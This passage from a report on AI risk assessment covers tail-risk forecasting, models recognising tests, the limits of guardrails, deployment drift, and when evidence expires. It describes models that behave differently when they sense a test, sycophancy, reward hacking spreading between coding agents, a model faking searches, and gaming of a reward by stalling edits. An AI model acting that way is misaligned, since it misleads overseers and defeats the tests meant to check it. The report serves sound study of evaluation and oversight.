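where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. Extending the line to a larger n predicts how risky the worst query will be among, say, 50,000 when the test set had only 1,000. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century. It shows that the highest values drawn from many different distributions follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel.

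The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted how likely the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit such instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, which raised the average error to about fiftyfold. The forecasts were too low, the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

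They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query looks dangerous. If each of 50,000 requests to the invented agent had a 0.01% chance of causing a wrongful payment, the retailer should expect five such payments, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%.

The forecasts have serious limits. Ten queries determine the whole line, so a different test set can give a different forecast. Jones and colleagues generated the queries with a language model and took test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not test whether the method still works when people start using the system differently. Their simulated attackers did not adapt. In most of the misuse experiments, they measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence or keyword, because sampling thousands of full answers would have taken too much computation. In a smaller experiment that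 did sample full answers, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the amount of sampling needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of any harmful answer to a given query, rather than the chance of one fixed sentence. Its method steers a copy of the model towards harmful answers, so that enough of them appear to count, and then corrects mathematically for the steering. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. As it writes, they repeatedly shift their sampling towards the partial answers that seem most likely to become harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using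 such estimates as inputs to the Anthropic forecasts, and warns that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often rare events occur across prompts without access to a model's internals. They break a rare event into levels of severity and multiply the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. If a tenth of prompts reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second and a tenth of those reach the third, the third level has a probability of one in a thousand. Testers can estimate that probability without waiting for such an event to occur by chance. The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations to measure how often models produce extremely long answers that waste computing power. But they drew the prompts from an artificial distribution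 built for the purpose, and they caution against reading the results as rates in deployment. The method reduces the number of tests needed but doesn't make the inputs more representative.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a large sample of realistic questions won't show how a system behaves in real use if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. The invented agent might notice that the order database always answers within a second, or that the customer's address doesn't exist. If it was more careful as a result, a million runs without a failure would bound its failure rate only in tests it recognises.

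*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing models transcripts and asking whether each came from a test. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. The paper cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues that found scores of up to 0.83 with different transcripts.

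A second measure is how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rate for Sonnet 5 as "significantly higher than in prior models". But the rate depends heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned a test less than 5% of the time in every condition.

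Neither measurement quite shows what an assessor needs to know, which is whether the model recognised the test while it was answering. A model can recognise a test without writing that down, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that asking it afterwards doesn't reveal whether it did so at the time.

Researchers also disagree about how much it matters that a model recognises a test. The same paper cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who made similar changes to models with publicly available weights and found small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.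 The error could also go in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it believes that simulated actions have no consequences.

Some assessors have decided that they can't rely on such results. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of three extreme scenarios from its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three and the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue any alignment assessment for the same reason. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show.

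One response is to replace invented tests with real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a de-identified conversation with an older model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, has the new model write the next reply, and grades that reply. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

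Replay also improved some forecasts. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across releases of GPT-5 models. When the real rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where they could compare replay with tests made of deliberately difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

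Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the replay software and the live service. The zero-failure bound still applies to replay, even though its inputs are more realistic. Williams and colleagues accept that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

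The invented retailer could replay last month's refund chats with version 4.3. Unlike with new conversations, it would already know the outcomes of many of those disputes. But the agent's tools are hard to replay, because a replay must not send real money and the order database has changed since the original chats. OpenAI faced the same problem with coding agents and used another model to imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool responses, a detector mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without that access, the rate was 11.6%.

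### NIST's proof about fixed guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that "no finite set of guardrails" can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters and rules that decide which requests an AI system will carry out. The proof supports a narrower conclusion than the announcement seems to imply about testing.

Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, models a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The guardrail's policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt. Following Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Vassilev then argues that no checker can verify every true statement about the blocked prompts.

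The statement in the proof has the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n". Suppose the checker could verify such a statement for a large n. A short program could then search all possible proofs, find the prompt and print it. This would contradict the statement, so the checker can't have verified it. A second theorem extends the result to systems that limit the length of prompts, as all real systems do.

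Vassilev concludes from this that some prompts will evade any policy, but the theorem doesn't establish that. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a filter that refused everything would stop every attack, though it would be useless. The conclusion is still plausible for filters that have to let ordinary requests through. Better support for it comes from Vassilev's other argument, that human language gives attackers endless ways to disguise what they want, and from the long record of successful attacks.

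The proof does not establish how often guardrails fail. If some prompt gets past the invented agent's rules, the failure rate among real requests could be one in ten or one in a trillion. The proof also doesn't give attackers a way to find that prompt, and Vassilev notes that adding rules against known attacks makes attackers' work harder.

In a related proof about programs written by AI agents, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that no set of mechanically checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. Pérez-Acle describes the theorems as worst-case statements that give no probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle was "adversarial rather than typical". A time limit on the programs makes every case checkable in principle, but a checker that is always right must sometimes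 run a program for nearly the whole limit.

The proof doesn't change the retailer's bound for ordinary customers, but it gives one more reason not to apply that bound to fraudsters. NIST recommends that operators keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The hypothetical agent's $200 cap limits the damage even from attacks nobody has thought of yet.

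## Why does a deployed AI system stop matching the one that was tested?

The invented retailer tested version 4.3 of its refund agent on 16 and 17 March. Suppose it releases that version on 20 March and its staff change nothing afterwards. The agent could still behave differently by June, because the retailer doesn't control everything the agent depends on. A supplier runs the model, couriers provide the delivery records, and customers write the requests.

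Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its behaviour or the relation between them. The example agent's inputs would drift if more customers began writing in Spanish. Its behaviour would drift if a new model answered the same message differently. The relation between inputs and behaviour would drift if a new consumer law extended the deadline for returns, because a refusal that was correct in March would now be a mistake.

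*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that AI providers make into three layers. Model-layer changes affect the trained network, for example through further training or storing its numbers at lower precision. System-layer changes affect the prompts, safety filters, retrieval, tools and routing around the network. Surface-layer changes make a chatbot behave differently from the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the same model. The table also includes changes from outside the provider.

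| What changes | Who can usually see it | What it undermines in the invented retailer's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider | Every test result |
| System prompt | Whoever edits it | The listed configuration, and results for any behaviour the edit affects |
| Serving infrastructure | The provider, sometimes only after an investigation | The assumption that every request reaches the same system |
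| Tools and retrieved data | The owner of the tool or data | The test conditions, including the copied order database |
| Memory | The operator, if it keeps logs | The assumption that each run starts fresh |
| Users and their requests | The operator, from its traffic | The 200 cases as a sample of real requests |
| Attackers' methods | The attackers, until the operator notices losses | Any estimate of how often attacks succeed |
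| Other agents | Whoever runs the shared workspace | Results from an agent tested alone |
| Learning during use | The provider | The idea of a fixed version |

### New weights under an old name

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds. New weights can change the answer to any request, so none of the retailer's 1,000 runs would be direct evidence about the new model.

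The retailer might not notice the switch. Many providers offer aliases, names that point to whichever version the provider currently recommends. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had put ten documented releases behind the name deepseek-chat over nineteen months. Software that used this name would have changed models without any change to its settings. Customers can often avoid this by requesting a fixed snapshot. Five of the nine providers in the study document identifiers that customers can pin in this way, but only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

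OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that gave ChatGPT's users new weights under the existing name GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model for the kinds of answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

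The tests before release had generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. People seemed to like the new version, but OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just rewarded the model for earning, so the result was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had reacted positively.

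OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

### Edited instructions

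A system prompt is text that the provider or operator places ahead of the user's message. Anyone with access can change it in minutes without retraining the model, and a test of the model alone will not reveal the change.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to code upstream of the bot added outdated instructions to its usual ones. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), one line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Grok began to post antisemitic replies, praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler".

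The underlying model had not changed. xAI says it normally tests a new model on its own, then as part of the bot with its system prompt. It did not say which tests, if any, this update had passed. Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off later that day, after the update had been live for 16 hours. They then found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions and removing some of them.

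On the day of the incident, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported a separate edit that instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Outsiders who saw only Grok's replies could not have reliably separated the effects of the two changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached Grok's users on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

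An edit that looks reasonable can also do harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, on 16 April 2026. To make the agent less wordy, the line limited it to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. After users complained about the product more generally, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed that this line caused a 3% drop for both Claude models tried, and the company removed it on 20 April.

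The invented retailer could make a similar mistake by telling its agent to keep replies under 50 words. To stay under the limit, the agent might stop asking for an order number before it pays.

### Serving infrastructure

The computers that run a model can change its behaviour even when the weights and prompt stay the same. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained how three overlapping bugs had degraded its Claude models' answers.

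On 5 August, a routing bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. From 25 August, a faulty setting on one type of server also sometimes caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or to make obvious syntax errors in code.

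The remaining bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Anthropic's software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable next tokens, and the bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong ones. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, but Anthropic removed the workaround in late August because its engineers thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as which operations had run just before.

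Users began to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. It began releasing a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared, and had extended it to all of its own service by 16 September. Its standard tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

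A fault like this affects people unevenly, which an average rate doesn't show. Once the routing bug had sent a user's request to the wrong server, later requests in the exchange were likely to go there too. A tester making 1,000 runs in mid-August might therefore have seen no misrouted requests, or far more than the eight expected from the average rate of 0.8%. The rate also differed by platform, so a test on one would have been poor evidence about another. At its peak, the bug affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

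Claude Code had further problems of this kind in 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the agent did before answering, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Internal tests had shown that less reasoning made the results slightly worse and the answers much faster. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change to save money on sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it continued to delete earlier reasoning at every later turn, so the agent kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and trials by staff. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

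Neither change affected the API, so a customer who tested the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had also been using different builds of Claude Code from the public. In an independent audit described by InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching before it changed code to editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match.

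In most of these cases, a user noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. But when a test catches a fault before release, the company usually has no incident to explain, so these cases don't show that tests rarely work.

### Measuring changes from outside

Customers who can't see a provider's changes can try to measure them. In an early and widely discussed attempt, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. They reported large changes, including a steep fall in the share of GPT-4's code that ran without edits.

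Critics replied that a change in formatting caused part of this fall. The June version often wrapped its code in extra marks, which stopped even correct code from running directly. The result was therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, though the formatting change could still matter to a company whose software ran the model's output without cleaning it first. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study was also limited because it compared two openly different versions and did not test whether a supposedly fixed version had changed.

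Repeated benchmarks can show whether a deployed model has changed, but they can be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their method sends the model a single letter, "x", and requests one token in reply. It uses only the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely candidates for that token. Almost any change to the weights or the serving software will shift these numbers slightly. They also fluctuate when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over many requests.

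The researchers tested their method on 290 altered versions of five small models with public weights. They scored each method by how well it separated altered models from originals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a 100-question algebra test and 0.670 for a comparison of the text of longer answers. At one OpenAI model's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with their method, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the text comparison.

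They then monitored 189 live endpoints, each one provider's service for one model, for a combined total of about 43 years. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that average rate, the invented retailer's endpoint would have about a one in five chance of changing in the three months between the March tests and the June review. But the rate varied widely. The researchers found nine changes across 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks and none across 19 at OpenAI. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might have expected to be the most stable.

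No provider confirmed any of these changes. Two replied that they could not share details, and one, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and one of the detected changes was probably just a superficial difference in how the software split text into tokens. The method can detect a single step of additional training, which might not affect how an agent handles refunds. An alert is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the risk has increased.

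Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the more common case, where customers can only send prompts and read the answers.

Detecting a change between last month's model and today's doesn't show whether either was the model in the provider's published safety tests. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a way to check this at nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that an answer from the API came from the system those results described. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while its API offers a dated version called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report does not state which dated version was tested.

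Anthropic came closest by stating that it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Six of the nine providers have terms of use that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

One person scored the providers and a co-author checked the evidence, so another team might score some details differently. Linking a deployed system to the one that was tested seems technically possible. Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. A tester who records the hash can later check whether the deployment has changed.

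### Data, memory and people

The rest of a configured system can change without any action by the provider. For example, the refund agent relies on couriers' records. If a courier replaced the status "delivered" with "left with neighbour", the agent might conclude that the parcel had never arrived. The retailer might not know about the change. The retailer's copied order database would still contain the old wording, so repeating the March tests would not reveal the problem.

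Retrieved data caused another problem for Grok a week after the MechaHitler incident. The newly released Grok 4 was answering questions about its surname with "Hitler" after searching the web for information about itself. In July, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) documented xAI's fix, which added lines to the system prompt telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them. The results of any test of those questions would have depended on what was on the web that day.

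Memory carries information from one use to the next. Most tests exclude its effects on purpose, as the retailer did when it restored the database after every run. OpenAI said ChatGPT's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. The hypothetical agent might store a customer's false claim that a manager had approved a refund, then rely on it a month later. The 1,000 test runs could not have revealed this failure because each one started fresh.

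People also change how they use a system. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, more than a year earlier. Sycophancy can do more harm in such conversations than in a request to fix a spreadsheet. Language changes too. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) notes that software for reading medical records has to handle new terms such as Zika, revised coding systems and changing documentation rules, and therefore recommends rechecking such systems regularly.

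A shift in the mix of requests can push a failure rate over the limit even if the agent treats every type of request as before. Suppose the invented agent wrongly pays 0.1% of false claims about parcels and 2% of false claims about subscriptions. If subscriptions make up 5% of false claims, the overall failure rate is about 0.2%. If the retailer then promotes a subscription service and the subscription share rises to 40%, the overall rate becomes 0.86%, above the limit of 0.5%.

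Attackers deliberately change their methods and have a reason to hide the changes. A red team that failed to trick the agent in March tested only the methods it knew then. If somebody finds a better method in May, the success rate of attacks rises even though the agent hasn't changed, and the retailer may learn of it only from its losses. Providers also sometimes modify a model to block a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets past its safeguards, and the update may change how the agent treats honest customers.

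### Other agents

Agents increasingly work in groups and read one another's output, which can also change their behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with agents that wrote code. Reward hacking here means cheating to pass an automated check. Each problem came with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task.

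Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which the software had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents were copies of the same model with fixed weights, so testing one alone would have poorly predicted its behaviour in a team.

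That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a cheat, because Vaid did not control who saw one in these live teams. Some problems may also have been easier to cheat on. In a later experiment, Vaid wrote the file's contents. Adding one accepted cheat raised the same model's cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

The starting rate of 44% was probably so high because the team instructions included a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated. An operator could add such a sentence as a harmless explanation and not think to repeat the assessment.

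Rejecting a cheat did not reliably prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat and its label still cheated. The effect of an accepted cheat varied between models. Seeing one raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

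Most of the effect disappeared when the conversation ended. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent had started with an empty file. Restarting agents may therefore limit the spread. However, all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

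Something similar happened without a planted cheat in a Google DeepMind simulation described in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026). In the simulation, 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. About an hour in, when the group had correctly solved 37, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

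It is harder to tell how strongly bad behaviour spreads in real incidents. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board. Those agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may not have caused all of their misbehaviour.

Suppose the invented retailer later runs 20 copies of its refund agent and lets them read one another's closed cases. If the software marks every paid claim as "resolved", the other 19 copies could treat one copy's wrongful refund as an example to follow. The March tests ran the agent alone, so they provide no evidence about this risk.

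### Learning during use

After any of these changes, somebody with enough access could still freeze the model's weights and test them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) argues that continual learning would leave evaluators without a fixed model to test. Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. A model that learned continually would update its weights as people used it, so after enough conversations the evaluation would describe a model that no longer existed.

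The essay illustrates this with a fictional coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies people, it may learn to give in whenever somebody objects. Its refusals could weaken over thousands of conversations without any attack, because the learning changes the same weights that store its safety training. According to the essay, an operator can delete a harmful document from a system's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit from a model's weights.

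Frequent testing would not fully solve the problem. If the model also learned from the tests, it could learn to pass them without becoming safer.

The argument is strongest in explaining why a version number would lose its meaning under continual learning. It is less convincing about present systems, because it treats an evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the next update. Grok's instructions, Anthropic's servers and Vaid's teams all changed how systems behaved without any change to the weights. Continual learning would make this problem worse and harder to trace.

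In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, the software company Cursor described how it retrains Composer, its coding model, on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs its tests and releases the new version if there is no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. This goes part of the way to continual learning at scale, which the essay's author, writing two months earlier, thought had not reached frontier models and was probably still far off.

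The weights stay fixed between releases, and Cursor tests each version before people use it, so this is a very fast form of the usual process and not yet the continuous learning that the essay describes. It still changed the model's behaviour in unplanned ways. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and the model could not lose points for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. The share of replies containing edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

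This approach is also used with strong models. Jackson and colleagues report improvements to Composer 1.5, and the later Composer 2.5 came close to the leading models on Cursor's own coding benchmark. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, compared with 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their highest reasoning settings.

The provider can test every version at this pace because testing is part of its release process. A customer would find this much harder. If the hypothetical retailer's supplier released a new model every five hours, the two days of testing in March could have spanned nine or ten versions.

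## When does a risk assessment expire?

The invented retailer's record for version 4.3 sets the next review for "17 June, or sooner if the system changes", which combines a fixed date with a trigger. The retailer could also have approved the agent only if it beat the limit by a margin wide enough to last until the next test. The date, the trigger and the margin all limit how long people rely on a result that is no longer true, but they fail in different circumstances.

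### Dates, triggers and margins

The main advantage of a fixed date is that nobody has to notice a change for a retest to happen. If a courier reworded its delivery statuses in April without telling the retailer, a June retest against an up-to-date copy of the order database could still expose the problem. Deadlines are also easy to enforce, which may be one reason companies and legislators use them.

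The drawback is that a change goes untested until the next review. If the supplier replaced the model on 24 March, the retailer would rely on an obsolete result for 12 weeks. A quarterly review would not have helped with Grok's faulty instructions, which were live for only 16 hours. If nothing has changed by June, the retailer pays for two days of testing and gains only some extra test runs.

A trigger avoids both problems if someone notices the event and recognises it. This is easy when the retailer raises its own refund cap, but a supplier's unannounced update won't set off a trigger. The retailer also has to anticipate the event and describe it clearly. A phrase like "a major update" leaves room for argument, especially when a team is in a hurry to release.

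*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model severe risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. The participants did not agree on how often to update such models, but they generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should prompt updates and that calendar schedules alone are not enough. According to the paper, updating only on a fixed schedule can be too slow when conditions change quickly and wasteful when they don't. Plausible triggers for an update include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new capability test result or the failure of a core assumption.

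This is expert opinion, and nobody has compared the two approaches on real outcomes. The workshop also dealt with catastrophic risks, whose causes are harder to list than those of a wrongful refund, but one of its suggestions would help with ordinary systems too. Participants wanted a record of the assumptions behind each number in a risk model, the evidence for them, and the level of confidence in each. Whoever maintains the model could then look up which numbers a new development undermines. The invented retailer's list would include "customers write in English", and a rise in Spanish messages would show that this assumption had failed.

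A margin of safety allows for some change. The retailer's limit is 0.5% and the upper bound from its tests was 0.3%, so the failure rate could rise by two thirds from that bound before exceeding the limit. If fraudsters' improving methods raised the rate by 10% a month, that would take a little over five months. But if the five runs of each case are even modestly correlated, the upper bound is already 0.54%, which leaves no margin.

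Margins work best for risks that grow gradually and at a known rate. They offer little protection against a sudden jump, such as when the subscription promotion raised the example agent's failure rate from about 0.2% to 0.86%.

### A margin in a published safety case

Google DeepMind's safety framework defines critical levels for dangerous capabilities, and the company sets an alert threshold below each one to leave a margin. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how this works for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the critical level either, so one result covers several models until then.

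The reviewers were examining a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a scheming model would need to be very good at stealth and also have situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. Tests suggested that Gemini did not have enough of these abilities.

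Six reviewers, who spent about four person-months on the case, recommend that anyone reviewing a safety case ask how long it stays valid and why. Their main concern about duration was that situational awareness, and some of the abilities that underlie stealth, also make a product more useful. Google DeepMind's engineers will therefore be working to add the abilities that the safety case depends on the model lacking, so the safety margin is likely to shrink quickly. The reviewers also want the safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

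The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. Without that information, nobody can say whether giving Gemini a better memory would invalidate the argument. However, the reviewers had little contact with the company and couldn't establish whether it had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

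### Evidence that expires in parts

Under the rules so far, an assessment is either wholly valid or wholly expired, although a change may affect only some of the evidence behind it. Srivastava addresses this in R-BED with an Evidence Validity Register, which has a separate entry for each piece of evidence. Each entry records the claim the evidence supports, the exact system configuration tested, an owner, the date of the evidence, a review date and, optionally, a hard expiry date.

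The assessor declares which components the evidence depends on and rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, somebody classifies the change as a patch, a minor change or a major one. Srivastava's default rules then determine the response.

| Size of the change | Evidence depends critically on the component | Component is relevant to the evidence | Component is peripheral |
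|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"No effect" means the organisation only records the change. "Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing permission to operate until a stated deadline, but it can't support new decisions. The retailer, for example, could not use it to justify raising the refund cap to $500. "Invalid" evidence no longer supports the claim, which goes back to "Unresolved".

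Suppose the invented retailer's supplier releases a new model and the retailer classifies this as a major change. The 1,000 test runs become invalid because they depend critically on the model. The 100 forced attempts to exceed the refund cap bypassed the agent, so they still show that the payment service rejects refunds above $200. The check of the automated judge against ten known failures also remains valid, as long as the judge runs on a different model from the agent. The retailer has to repeat the test runs, but meanwhile it still knows that it can't lose more than $200 on any one refund.

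Evidence still needs an end date in case no change triggers an earlier review. Srivastava writes that evidence has "a validity period, not a refresh rate", so somebody reviews it when the period ends or when a declared dependency changes, whichever comes first. Permission to run the system can't outlast the hard expiry date of any evidence it depends on. If such evidence becomes invalid or needs a retest, the person who authorised the system has to review the authorisation.

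Srivastava applies the same logic to improvements, on the principle that "every intervention is a new claim" and needs evidence of its own.

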